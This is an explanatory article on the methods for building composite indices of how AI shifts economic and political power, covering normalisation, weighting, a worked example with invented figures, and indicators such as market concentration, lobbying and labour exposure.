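# Building valid composite indices of AI-driven shifts in economic and political power

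## What a composite index is and why people want one for AI

A composite index is a single number calculated from several measurements by a stated rule. The best known is the Human Development Index, in which the United Nations Development Programme combines income, health and education into one score for each country. Some researchers now want a similar index for artificial intelligence (AI). They worry that AI may be moving power away from citizens and workers and towards a few firms, a few states or AI systems themselves, and they want a way to measure whether this is happening.

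No single statistic measures power, but many could each measure part of it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence as AI takes over work and decisions, lists many such measures. For the economy, the list includes labour's share of national income, AI's share, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, it includes the proportion of widely consumed content that humans still produce. For politics, it includes the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. Economists have measured the labour share for decades, but counting the corporate decisions that AI makes would need a new kind of survey.

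Each item on that list is an indicator, a single measured series such as a market share or a survey result. A dashboard is a set of indicators shown side by side with no overall score. Clerc, Gaini and Blanchet, in *Recommendations of the Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi Report*, describe dashboards as a way to understand the several facets of economic performance and quality of life, and contrast them with composite indices of well-being. The list in the disempowerment paper could serve as a dashboard, since its items don't need to be combined into a total.

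*The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a composite index of how unevenly power is spread among the people and organisations around AI, and gives two reasons for it. The first is that a free, democratic society depends on no group becoming dominant, so citizens need a way to watch for that happening, much as existing indices track how democratic each country is. The second is that indices have changed policy debates before, and a number for power could draw attention that now goes mostly to what AI can do and how many people use it.

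### From indicators to one number

The simplest rule for combining indicators is a weighted sum:

$$CI_t = w_1 I_{1,t} + w_2 I_{2,t} + \dots + w_Q I_{Q,t}$$

Here $CI_t$ is the index in year $t$, $Q$ is the number of indicators, $I_{q,t}$ is the score of indicator $q$ in that year, and $w_q$ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. The scores have to be on a common scale, because nobody can sensibly add a percentage to a sum in dollars. Converting the raw figures to such a scale is called normalisation, and one common way to do it is

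$$I_{q,t} = \frac{x_{q,t} - a_q}{b_q - a_q}$$

where $x_{q,t}$ is the raw figure, $a_q$ is the raw value that scores 0 and $b_q$ is the raw value that scores 1. The values $a_q$ and $b_q$ are the goalposts.

The formula is the easy part. Six researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, then a body of thirty democracies) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote the standard guide to everything around it, the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). "Composite indicator" is their name for a composite index. They set out ten steps:

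1. Define the thing to measure, divide it into parts, and write down the criteria for choosing indicators.
2. Choose indicators that are relevant, sound and widely available, with stand-ins where the ideal data do not exist.
3. Estimate missing values, and record how reliable each estimate is.
4. Study how the indicators move together, and compare that pattern with the definition in step 1.
5. Normalise the indicators.
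6. Give the indicators weights and combine them.
7. Recompute the index under other defensible choices, and find out which choices move it most.
8. Go back to the underlying data to see which indicators drive the result.
9. Compare the index with other published measures.
10. Present the result in a form that readers will interpret correctly.

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* describes this as an ideal sequence and warns that a choice at one step can constrain the others. It says that building an index owes more to the modeller's craft than to agreed scientific rules, and it leaves judgments about the definition at step 1 to experts in the subject. This matters for AI because those experts disagree about what "power" means, and a team could carry out steps 3 to 10 perfectly and still have an index of the wrong thing.

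### The quarrel over aggregating at all

The social indicators movement of the 1970s refused to combine its indicators into one number, and many researchers have done the same since. Sharpe (2004), in *Literature Review of Frameworks for Macro-indicators*, divides the field into aggregators and non-aggregators. Aggregators believe that a summary figure can capture something real, and that a "bottom line" attracts press coverage and, through it, the attention of policymakers. Non-aggregators would stop at a good set of indicators, mainly because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary.

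Gross domestic product, like a composite index, adds up unlike things. A haircut and a tonne of steel can go into the same total because each has a market price, and economic theory explains why prices are reasonable weights. No market sets the value of a percentage point of labour's share of income relative to a percentage point of the world's computing power. Whoever builds an index of AI and power therefore has to decide how much each indicator counts, and giving them all the same weight is also a judgement. The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements" whichever method produces them.

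Amartya Sen, an economist who helped design the Human Development Index, argues in *A Decade of Human Development* (2000) that nobody should expect a value-neutral formula to supply an index's weights. People should publicly debate any weights that someone proposes. The weights remain contestable, but on this view it is better to publish them than to leave them unstated, because critics can then challenge them.

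Researchers who report indicators separately instead of combining them also make choices about weighting. An indicator that a dashboard leaves out has, in effect, a weight of zero. Sharpe notes that many studies without an index still count how many of their indicators are rising and how many are falling. This tally is a crude index in which every indicator counts equally, however far it has moved.

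People also want a single index because it attracts attention. In the late 1980s the economist Mahbub ul Haq was planning the United Nations' Human Development Reports as an alternative to judging countries by gross national product (GNP), the total income of their residents. He was unsure about a single index at first, but came to support one because he thought that people given a set of tables would go back to GNP when they needed a summary. Sen recalled in The Independent that Haq wanted a measure "of the same level of vulgarity as the GNP - just one number", but one that took more account of how people live. Sen had opposed aggregation on methodological grounds. According to Sharpe, Sen later decided that this position had been too purist, since separate indicators would never have started the same debate.

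This is only one case, and the people telling it were involved in the index. Sharpe, who helped build an index of economic well-being, is not neutral either. The OECD handbook cites a 2006 survey that found more than 160 composite indices, few of which are widely known. A single number may be necessary for the kind of fame Haq wanted, but it is plainly not sufficient.

Sen was also more guarded about the index than the story of a conversion suggests. In the 2000 article, he warned readers not to make too much of it, or of any similar index, even though he had helped design it. He thought the real merit of the reports was that they paid attention to many things at once. He attributed the long dominance of national income to the assumption that there can be only one measure. Under that assumption, income is hard to displace because it obviously has some value. Haq accepted the assumption and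 challenged GNP successfully, but Sen would have preferred to reject it.

Official bodies are divided over whether to publish composite indices. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, and according to the OECD handbook, national and international agencies have built more and more composite indices over the past few decades. Many government departments still avoid them because, Sharpe explains, they want to look neutral, which is difficult once they have chosen weights. He suggests that they collect the data and leave the indices to non-governmental organisations, which are freer to take a position. By the same reasoning, universities or charities would build an index of AI and power, largely from figures that statistical offices already publish.

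Publishers of an AI index should probably include its indicators alongside it. A reader who distrusts the weights can then use the indicators directly and lose very little, though the single number will still reach more people than the table.

### Ranking countries and tracking change

The handbook is meant to help with indices that compare and rank countries. It mentions following a country's progress over time as one advantage of an index, but it mostly drops the symbol for time from its formulas and lists "Time dimension and longitudinal datasets" among the topics for future versions. This doesn't match what people mainly want to know about AI, which is whether power is shifting. Whether it has shifted further in France than in Canada is a secondary question.

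A ranking shows only relative positions, so if AI cut labour's share of income by three percentage points in every country at once, a ranking of countries by labour share would not change. Sharpe recounts that an expert group on social indicators for the European Union, which included the economist Tony Atkinson, wanted each country's level of performance published instead of its rank. The group's reason was that a ranking can't show when every country is doing badly.

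Tracking change over time requires a fixed scale, so that a score of 0.5 means the same in 2024 as in 2026. It won't if the builder sets the ends of the scale at each year's lowest and highest values. The OECD handbook advises that fixed weights can also be justified when the aim is to follow how a set of variables evolves, but that weights should change over time when the aim is to set priorities.

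A single country also yields very little data. A ranking of a hundred countries gives the builder a hundred rows for studying how the indicators move together (step 4). One country over three years gives only three, and the handbook advises against that kind of statistical analysis when the sample is small relative to the number of indicators.

The Atkinson group thought the case for tracking changes was strongest where figures are not comparable between countries but their errors stay constant over time. For example, if one country's disclosure rules always miss the same part of corporate political spending, comparing that country with a stricter one would be misleading, but the trend within the first country would still be roughly accurate.

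The direction of a trend can depend on which data series the index builder picks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that the gap in AI capabilities between the United States and China could grow on one metric and shrink on a closely related one. Which metric is right depends on how much a measured gain in capability is worth, a question that metric designers often have not asked.

### A worked example with invented numbers

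A small example shows how the parts of a composite index fit together. It covers one imaginary country in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and all its figures are invented. The index uses three indicators to track a shift of power from citizens and workers towards AI companies, and a higher score means a larger shift.

Indicator A is the share of AI computing capacity that the five largest owners hold. Its invented values are 60, 66 and 72 percent, which are close to the real figures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the global total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

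Indicator B is labour's share of national income, roughly the part of a country's output that workers receive as pay and benefits. The invented values are 57.0, 56.5 and 56.0 percent. The real American figure is lower. GDN Online reported that it fell to 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026) series, the share fell again in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.9 percent. The decline began decades ago and its causes include weaker unions and globalisation, so AI cannot explain all of it.

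Indicator C is political spending by AI companies, at $50 million, $80 million and $150 million.

The goalposts are 40 and 100 percent for A, and $0 and $200 million for C. For B they run downwards, from 65 percent (score 0) to 45 percent (score 1), because a falling labour share is what should raise the index. The normalisation formula needs no change to handle that. In 2024 the three scores are:

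$$I_A = \frac{60-40}{100-40} = 0.33 \qquad I_B = \frac{57-65}{45-65} = 0.40 \qquad I_C = \frac{50-0}{200-0} = 0.25$$

With equal weights of one third each, the index for 2024 is

$$CI_{2024} = \frac{0.33 + 0.40 + 0.25}{3} = 0.33$$

The same arithmetic gives the other two years.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: top five owners' share of AI computing | 60% | 66% | 72% |
| B: labour's share of national income | 57.0% | 56.5% | 56.0% |
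| C: political spending by AI companies | $50m | $80m | $150m |
| Score for A | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Score for B | 0.40 | 0.425 | 0.45 |
| Score for C | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Index (equal weights) | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

An index of 0.58 means that the three indicators are, on average, 58 percent of the way from their lower to their upper goalposts, not that anyone has lost 58 percent of their power.

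The top three rows of the table are a dashboard, with nine figures in two different units and no overall result. A tally of the kind many non-aggregators use would be the same for both years, because all three indicators moved towards the companies each time. The index rises by 0.09 in the first year and by 0.16 in the second, so it shows an acceleration that the tally does not.

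## Defining power and choosing indicators of it

The worked example skipped the first of the OECD handbook's ten steps by averaging scores for computing capacity, labour's share of income and political spending without defining power. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert, Lazar, Singh and Heidari, 2025) proposes a definition, and most of the paper is about that first step.

### Power as a relation between two actors

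Kim and colleagues start from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power, in which A has power over B when A's wishes change what B does, or is inclined to do, in the direction A wants. Power is then a relation between two actors. A company may have a lot of power over the people who use its chatbot and very little over the government of its home country, so Kim and colleagues think it futile to look for a single figure for the company's total power.

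Dahl's critics pointed to forms of power that this definition can miss. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described the power to keep a question from coming up for decision, and Steven Lukes described the power to shape what people want. Kim and colleagues accept that their framework could be extended to include both.

They write A's power over B as a vector, an ordered list of separate values:

$$(\text{bases},\ \text{means},\ \text{scope},\ \text{degree},\ \text{cost to } A,\ \text{cost to } B)$$

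The bases are the resources A could draw on, and the means are the ways A uses them to influence B. The scope is the set of B's actions that A can affect, and the degree is how far A can change the probability that B takes one of them. The two costs are what A gives up to exert its influence and what B gives up when it complies. The table gives illustrative entries of the vector for a technology company and a government.

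| | Company's power over government | Government's power over company |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Money, computing capacity, AI models, expert staff | Legal authority, public budget |
| Means | Lobbying, advice on draft laws, threats to move abroad | Laws, fines, purchasing contracts |
| Scope | Votes on AI bills, choice of supplier | Product design, sales to particular countries |
| Degree | Change in the chance that a bill passes | Change in the chance of a product redesign |
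| Cost to the side exerting power | Lobbying fees, bad publicity | Inspectors' pay, lost investment |
| Cost to the other side | Angry voters | Lost sales, slower releases |

The degree is the entry closest to what people ordinarily mean by power, and it is the hardest to measure. Suppose a parliament would pass a disclosure law with probability 0.60 if an AI company did nothing, and with probability 0.35 if the company lobbied against it. The degree of the company's power over that vote is

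$$0.35 - 0.60 = -0.25$$

or a cut of 25 percentage points. But nobody can observe both probabilities. The company either lobbies or it doesn't, and the parliament votes once. Researchers would have to estimate the missing figure from many similar votes, or ask people who were in the room.

The cost to B also needs a firmer definition. Kim and colleagues describe it as the cost of complying with A in their main text, but as the cost of refusing in the caption to a diagram. A government has a strong reason to resist a company if complying would lose it an election, but it is in a weak position if refusing would cut off its only supplier of AI services. An index could use either cost, but its builders would have to choose one before collecting data.

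Bases of power are much easier to count because chips, money and models leave records. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts industry's share of notable AI models at over 90 percent. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia accounted for 83 percent of the value of AI chip sales in the first quarter of 2026. These figures show who could exert influence. But a base has no effect until somebody uses it, and a rich company with no interest in a law may affect it less than a small pressure group with close contacts in the ministry.

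Kim and colleagues list reducing power to resources as a common mistake in measuring it. But their preliminary reading, that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups, rests on cheaper hardware, rising private investment and the spread of highly capable models, all of which they class as changes in the bases of power. The conclusion is plausible, but it relies mostly on the kind of evidence they warn against.

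Kim and colleagues' framework has four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. Each group can have power over the other three, which makes twelve relations. Each relation has a vector of six entries, so the index has 72 cells. Kim and colleagues suggest that a final version might split the technology sector into ten actors, which would make thirteen actors, 156 relations and 936 cells. They also want to publish a power profile for each actor, a set of scores for each pair, and a written report. Their "index" would be closer to a large dashboard than to the single number in the worked example, although the framework allows for adding the scores up. They think some inequalities of power are desirable, such as a government's greater power to make rules, so the goal isn't a score of zero.

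One proposal is to choose the indicators using the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everybody's answers, and answer again until the replies settle. The panel would include companies, universities, governments and civil society. An opening round would ask whether the whole idea makes sense, and later rounds would deal with actors, indicators and missing data. Anonymity matters more than usual here because the panellists have power over one another. Someone from a charity may not want to contradict a well-known professor or a company engineer in an open meeting. Stable replies would show that the panel agrees, but it may agree on an indicator only because no other indicator has data.

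The paper published in the October 2025 conference proceedings presents a framework and a plan for choosing indicators, but its cells are empty and it contains no scores.

### Losing power to nobody in particular

Dahl defines power as a relation between human actors, and Kim and colleagues deliberately leave out the power of algorithms themselves. Their index could therefore miss a case in which people lose influence and no other person or organisation gains it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes this possibility.

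"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function, because firms need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, competition will push firms and states to use it, including those that would rather not. The need for people then shrinks, and deliberate steering weakens too, because a strike is less of a threat when nobody needs the strikers' work. People's loss of influence in one system can also spread to another. Companies that depend less on workers could use their profits to influence the law, and the new law could make it easier to replace more workers.

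Institutions could protect people whose work is no longer needed, for example by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who live on state payments and contribute little tax have less to bargain with, while the government gains a hold over them. How much power they would lose depends largely on whether votes and constitutional rights keep their force when the state no longer needs its citizens' labour or money. States that live on oil revenue offer some evidence, since they tend to respond less to their citizens, but no state has ever stopped needing both.

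An index of this kind of loss needs different indicators. Besides those in the first section, the paper proposes measuring how deep people's relationships with AI systems go, how large a role AI has in courts, policymaking and security services, and whether democratic procedures still change outcomes. It also proposes a category for AI's share of national income, separate from labour and capital. National accounts have no such category, so an AI system's earnings mostly appear as profit for the company that owns or uses it. Finally, the paper proposes tracking how changes in one area affect another, for instance through AI's part in lobbying.

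Some familiar indicators could mislead. In the milder version of the paper's scenario, incomes rise while people's share of economic decisions falls, so an index that included living standards would improve as the problem got worse. The paper also leaves open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. For example, if a minister approves an AI-drafted policy after reading it for a minute, a count of human decisions will include that approval, even though the minister may have had little influence on the policy.

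Stead and Hobbs focus more narrowly on extreme AI-driven concentration of power. They define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even against resistance, an idea they borrow from the sociologist Max Weber. They call concentration extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group acquire enough power to severely disempower most people, in a way that others can no longer contest or reverse. Shares of chips and computing capacity relate to the acquisition of power, but they do not show whether anybody has used that power against the majority, or whether the majority could still undo the result.

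Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, proposed a composite index for the cultural part of the disempowerment argument, the Cultural Human Influence Index. For country or region $j$ in period $t$ it is

$$\text{C-HII}_{j,t} = w_p\,\pi_{p,j,t} + w_s\,\pi_{s,j,t} + w_r\,\pi_{r,j,t} + w_d\,\pi_{d,j,t}$$

This is the weighted sum from the first section with four indicators, but the direction is reversed, as a high score means that people still have a lot of influence. The four parts are:

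$$\pi_p = 1 - \sum_d \alpha_d A_d \qquad \pi_s = \frac{\sum_c r_c H_c}{\sum_c r_c} \qquad \pi_r = \frac{\rho_{HH}}{\rho_{HH}+\rho_{HA}} \qquad \pi_d = \min\!\left(1, \frac{S_{AI}}{S_{base}}\right)$$

- *Production* ($\pi_p$) is the share of people's attention that goes to human-made work. $A_d$ is AI's share of the attention in a field $d$, such as music, and $\alpha_d$ is the importance of that field.
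- *Selection* ($\pi_s$) is the share of decisions about what to show people that humans meaningfully oversee. $H_c$ is that share on a channel $c$, and $r_c$ is the channel's reach.
- *Participation* ($\pi_r$) is the share of social time that people spend with other people, $\rho_{HH}$, and not with AI, $\rho_{HA}$.
- *Diversity* ($\pi_d$) compares the variety of AI-made culture, $S_{AI}$, with the variety of human-made culture, $S_{base}$. The measure of variety is Shannon entropy, which is high when works are spread evenly over many languages, styles and values.

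If people spend 20 hours a week with each other and 5 with AI companions, the participation score is 20/25, or 0.80. If both figures halve, the score stays the same, although people spend half as much time together. The diversity score has a similar weakness, which Sahoo acknowledges. If AI made human culture less varied, the baseline would fall and the score could rise. The selection score counts a human overseer only if that person overrides the algorithm often enough, so an editor who rarely disagrees with a good recommendation system would not count.

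Sahoo wants citizen assemblies, with members drawn by lot, to set the weights and the importance of each field. The index has no scores yet. Production might be the most feasible part to measure, if AI-made works can be identified, while participation would need surveys and logs from people's devices.

### Market shares and how to add them up

Shares of a market are the most familiar indicators of economic power. The standard way to turn a list of them into one number is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, then

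$$HHI = 0.40^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30$$

A monopoly has an HHI of 1. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 for this market. American competition authorities multiply the HHI by 10,000, so this market scores 3,000. They treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The HHI distinguishes markets that indicator A in the worked example scores the same. In 2026 the top five owners held 72 percent of computing capacity, so indicator A is 72 percent and its score is 0.53, however that share is divided among the five. They would contribute about 0.10 to the HHI if each held 14.4 percent, but 0.46 if one held 68 percent and the others 1 percent each. In the second case, one company could dictate terms to nearly everyone else.

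Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, applied the HHI to a network of organisations. They started from 36 developers of large AI models, ran monthly Google searches from November 2022 to October 2026 for news of their deals and partnerships, and used a language model to extract ties between organisations from more than 13,000 documents. They checked 50 extracted ties by hand and confirmed 45 in full. Of the other five, four had sources they could no longer check and one had the wrong status. To calculate the HHI, they used each company's fraction of all ties as its share.

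The AI computing and hardware network includes 740 companies and has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 0.054, equivalent to about 18 equal-sized firms. This was the highest HHI among the parts examined, compared with 0.036 for AI models and 0.026 for data. Even so, it is only 540 on the scale competition authorities use, which would usually indicate a competitive market.

By contrast, Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. That firm's squared share alone is about 7,400. The two figures differ so much because ties are a poor measure of sales. In the network, a multi-billion-dollar chip order and a small partnership each count as one tie in the month they appear. The 740 companies also include buyers, not only sellers. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that revenue shares would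 probably show more concentration.

They also conclude that concentration has been rising even as the number of companies grows. Two of their measures support this from 2024 onwards: the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when all companies have the same number of ties to 1 when one company has them all, and the share of ties that the top tenth of companies hold. But they also count an upward trend in 1/HHI as evidence of rising concentration, when it shows the opposite, since the HHI falls as 1/HHI rises.

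Concentration can fall while inequality rises. If ten newcomers with two ties each join two companies with 50 ties each, the leaders' shares drop from 50 to about 42 percent each, and the HHI falls from 0.50 to 0.35. But inequality rises sharply, because the companies were equal before and now two of the twelve hold 83 percent of the ties. Index builders who want to measure how much the leaders dominate the market should prefer the HHI here, which shows that the supply chain became less concentrated. The Gini coefficient measures the gap between the leaders and the fringe.

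### Drawing the market

Market share depends on how the market is defined. Akimitsu calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, for several layers of the AI industry. The use of advanced AI models scores about 1,150, cloud computing 1,410, and the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI chips 4,174. The packaging step that joins memory and processor scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000, the maximum, because one company makes them all. An index that defined "the AI market" as models would show healthy competition, while one that defined it as chipmaking equipment would show a monopoly.

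Measured concentration depends on who counts as an owner, even for the same products. Akimitsu's sample includes 164 models released in 2025. Counting each developer separately gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 490. Chinese organisations made 48 percent of the models and American ones 41 percent, so counting by country gives about 4,000 from these two shares alone. The first figure is the one to use if the concern is dominance by a few companies, and the second if it is dominance by a few states.

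The 1,150 for model use is calculated from shares of one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to models from many companies. It leaves out people who open a chatbot in its own app. Akimitsu calls the figure a snapshot of one platform and labels it a stand-in for the whole market.

Definitions of computing capacity vary too. Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's estimate in the first section was 71 percent for those three plus Meta and Oracle. If both figures measured the same thing at the same time, Meta and Oracle would have at most about 4 percent between them, which is hard to believe. The dates or the definitions must differ, and an index that used one source for one year and the other for the next would record a change that never happened.

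Accounting rules can have the same effect. In September 2026, many news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, its current sales scaled up to a full year, was $70 billion. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the $70 billion included the full value of sales through partners, which is how OpenAI's competitor Anthropic counts them. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model and the cloud company keeps $20, the model's developer could count either $100 or $80 as revenue.

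The choice of rule affects market share. Suppose OpenAI's competitors together had revenue of $100 billion. With $50 billion, OpenAI's share would be 33 percent. With $70 billion, it would be 41 percent, and its contribution to the HHI would rise from 0.11 to 0.17, even though no customer had changed supplier. Either rule is defensible, but the index has to apply the same one to all companies in all years. That requires companies to publish enough detail to convert the figures, and they decide much of what they publish.

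### Why concentration is not market power

Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing its customers. Economists once inferred it directly from market concentration, but most now reject that inference. Akimitsu cites Carl Shapiro's objection that a market can become more concentrated through healthy competition, as an efficient firm wins customers. Trends in concentration can also reverse depending on how the market is defined. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally from 1990 to 2014 but fell locally, as large chains opened branches in more towns and competed with the firms already there.

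Akimitsu defends using the HHI for chipmaking by arguing that each layer is a single step with few or no substitutes. This argument is more convincing for chip-printing machines than for AI models, since a software developer can often switch between models within days.

A small market can also confer a great deal of power. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need in tiny amounts. If gallium is 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, a 10 percent rise in its price raises that cost by only 0.01 percent. But a manufacturer that can't get any gallium can't make the chip. China put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. In the vector of Kim and colleagues, the refineries are the base, the export ban is the means, and American chip production falls within the scope. An index that weighted each market by its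 sales would give gallium almost no weight.

### Ownership, lobbying, state use and expert ratings

Ownership shares can reveal control that market shares do not. If company X owns 51 percent of company Y, and Y owns 51 percent of Z, then X can usually decide what Z does, even though its economic stake in Z is only 26 percent. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for tracing such chains and notes that shareholders can have outsized influence even without majority stakes. Ownership of news media matters politically as well as economically. In 1983 about fifty companies owned half of the American media, and by 2000 only six did, according to *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026), a study of media concentration in 77 countries and seven AI systems.

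Ownership data for AI companies are patchy. In early February 2026, Ars Technica described a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, while Yahoo Finance reported the same day that a deal for roughly $20 billion was close. Cen and colleagues found both reports in their documents. An indicator based on the first figure would be about five times as large as one based on the second, so index builders should count only completed investments, even though the indicator will then respond more slowly.

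Network measures also define importance in several ways. In the main ranking by Cen and colleagues, Google has the most ties and most often lies on the shortest path between two other organisations. OpenAI comes first on PageRank, which gives more credit for ties to well-connected organisations, and Nvidia reaches the most organisations within two steps downstream. Abeltino and colleagues warn that totals such as trade volumes can stay the same while dependence shifts, for example when a country that bought from two suppliers starts buying everything from one. For an index of power, the number of alternatives a buyer has left seems more useful than the number of times a company appears in the news.

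Lobbying is indicator C in the worked example. Spending on it is some evidence that a company has moved from holding resources (the bases of power) to using them (the means), but it doesn't measure how much power the company has. Spending may rise because a company is getting its way or because lawmakers have started to threaten it. A company so influential that nobody proposes to regulate it may spend very little, and this is the agenda-setting power that Bachrach and Baratz described. A better indicator would compare the outcomes of bills that AI companies lobbied on with those of similar bills they ignored. It would take far more work to build, and the comparison would always be open to dispute because companies choose which bills to fight.

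Governments' use of AI is harder still to measure, since much of it takes place inside ministries, police forces and armies. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), a study of ten industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024, uses proxies. It measures administrative capacity with the United Nations' E-Government Development Index, which combines education, online public services and telecommunications, and the visibility of AI's risks with a public database of AI incidents, compiled largely from media reports. Neither records how many decisions a government has handed to AI, and the incident count would rise if journalists simply became more interested. The study sensibly separates the United Nations index into its three parts, since good broadband and a well-educated population are not signs that officials use AI.

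In the supply chain mapped by Cen and colleagues, governments are mostly customers. The United States, India and the American federal agencies were at the bottom of a ranking from suppliers to recipients, and chip and computing suppliers such as TSMC were at the top. This ranking would understate governments' power if used as an indicator of it, because it used only ties in which one side provides something to the other. It left out regulation, the main way governments have power over companies. The same dataset includes the British competition regulator's decision in October 2025 to give Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to consider stricter rules for the company.

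Indicators of the means of power can cover legal powers as well as money and machines. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) scores what states may do about false information, giving 1 point for the power to require corrections, 2 for removing content, 3 for fines and 5 for imprisonment. A similar score could cover a government's powers to inspect AI models or to order a company to hand over data. It would still measure only the law on paper, so a state that never uses its powers would score as high as one that uses the same powers weekly.

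When no other data exist, index builders can ask experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round Delphi study, 272 specialists rated 24 risks, the responsibility of six types of actor, and the vulnerability of different actors and sectors. Experts can rate things that leave no records, such as how much influence a company has over a government. But the study's organisers caution that their panellists have no track record as forecasters, that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and that 79 percent of the panel came from Europe or North America. Democracy indices also depend on expert scores, and political scientists disagree about how far to trust them. In an AI index, expert ratings would be most useful for judging how much influence an actor has, with the panel answering narrow questions about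 particular decisions.

### Indicators that reflect power and indicators that make it up

Some indicators are symptoms of the thing they measure. Several thermometers in one room all respond to the same temperature, and each is slightly wrong in its own way. Statisticians call such indicators reflective, and write

$$x_i = \lambda_i\,\eta + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\eta$ is the construct (the temperature), $x_i$ is the reading on indicator $i$, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly that indicator responds, and $\varepsilon_i$ is its error. The indicators should move together, because one cause drives them all. If someone removes a thermometer, the average becomes a little less precise but still measures temperature.

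Other indicators jointly make up the construct, and statisticians call them formative:

$$\eta = \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \dots + \gamma_Q x_Q$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is how much indicator $i$ contributes. In the Human Development Index, for example, health, education and income together define development, rather than being effects of some hidden quantity. A country could become healthier and poorer in the same year without either figure being wrong. Without health, the index would cover only income and education.

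Most indicators of power in this section are formative. Owning chips, owning shares in other companies and having friends in parliament are different ways to be powerful, and a company may have one without the others, so a weak correlation between them is no reason to discard any. When twenty experts rate the same company's influence on the same law, their ratings are reflective, and a lack of correlation between one expert's ratings and the others' is a reason to check that expert's ratings.

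Labour's share of income is harder to classify. It may fall because employers have gained power over workers, in which case the fall is a symptom of lost power. But income is also part of workers' power, since people with less of it have less to spend on strikes, campaigns and lawyers. Index builders have to say which role they intend the indicator to play, because that determines how to handle it when it is missing or problematic.

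Suppose the builder of the worked example drops the indicator that covers workers because it has barely moved. With equal weights, the remaining two indicators give 0.29 in 2024 and 0.64 in 2026, an increase of 0.35. The original index rose by 0.25, from 0.33 to 0.58. The new index measures only how much computing capacity the largest owners hold and how much AI companies spend on politics, so it would give the same result if wages doubled. A reader might still take it for a more sensitive version of the original.

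## Measuring labour displacement

Labour's share of national income was the only indicator in the worked example that concerned workers. It is a poor guide to displacement, which means workers losing jobs, hours or pay because AI does work they did. The share can change for reasons other than AI, and it can stay level while programmers lose income and electricians gain it. Researchers have built more specific measures, but many record something that comes before displacement or may never lead to it.

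An invented call centre with 100 staff illustrates the difference between exposure, use, adoption and displacement. AI could halve the time staff need for 60 percent of their tasks, which is exposure. Twenty of them use a chatbot to draft replies, which is use. The company then buys a system that answers customers directly, which is adoption. A year later it employs 90 people, and the loss of ten jobs is displacement if AI caused the cut.

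| Layer | Question | Usual sources |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | What could AI do? | Ratings of lists of tasks |
| Use | What do people do with it? | Chat logs, surveys of workers |
| Adoption | Which firms have made it part of their work? | Business surveys, job adverts |
| Displacement | Who has lost jobs, hours or pay? | Payrolls, household surveys, unemployment claims |

A change in one layer doesn't guarantee a change in the next. If AI cuts a call centre's staff time per customer by 20 percent, and lower prices bring in 25 percent more customers, the centre needs as many staff as before, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Exposure, use and adoption would all have risen without any displacement. Many newspaper readers who see that "40 percent of jobs are exposed to AI" will take this measure of exposure for a measure of displacement.

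### How an exposure score is made

According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, the vast majority of headline-making studies of AI and jobs rely on a single set of exposure scores. The scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), a paper by a team led from OpenAI.

The source data come from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes each occupation as a list of tasks. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports 18,796 occupation-task pairs across 923 occupations in version 30.2.

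A rater then judges whether AI could cut the time a task takes by at least half without making the result worse, and puts the task in one of four classes:

- *E0*: AI can't save that much time.
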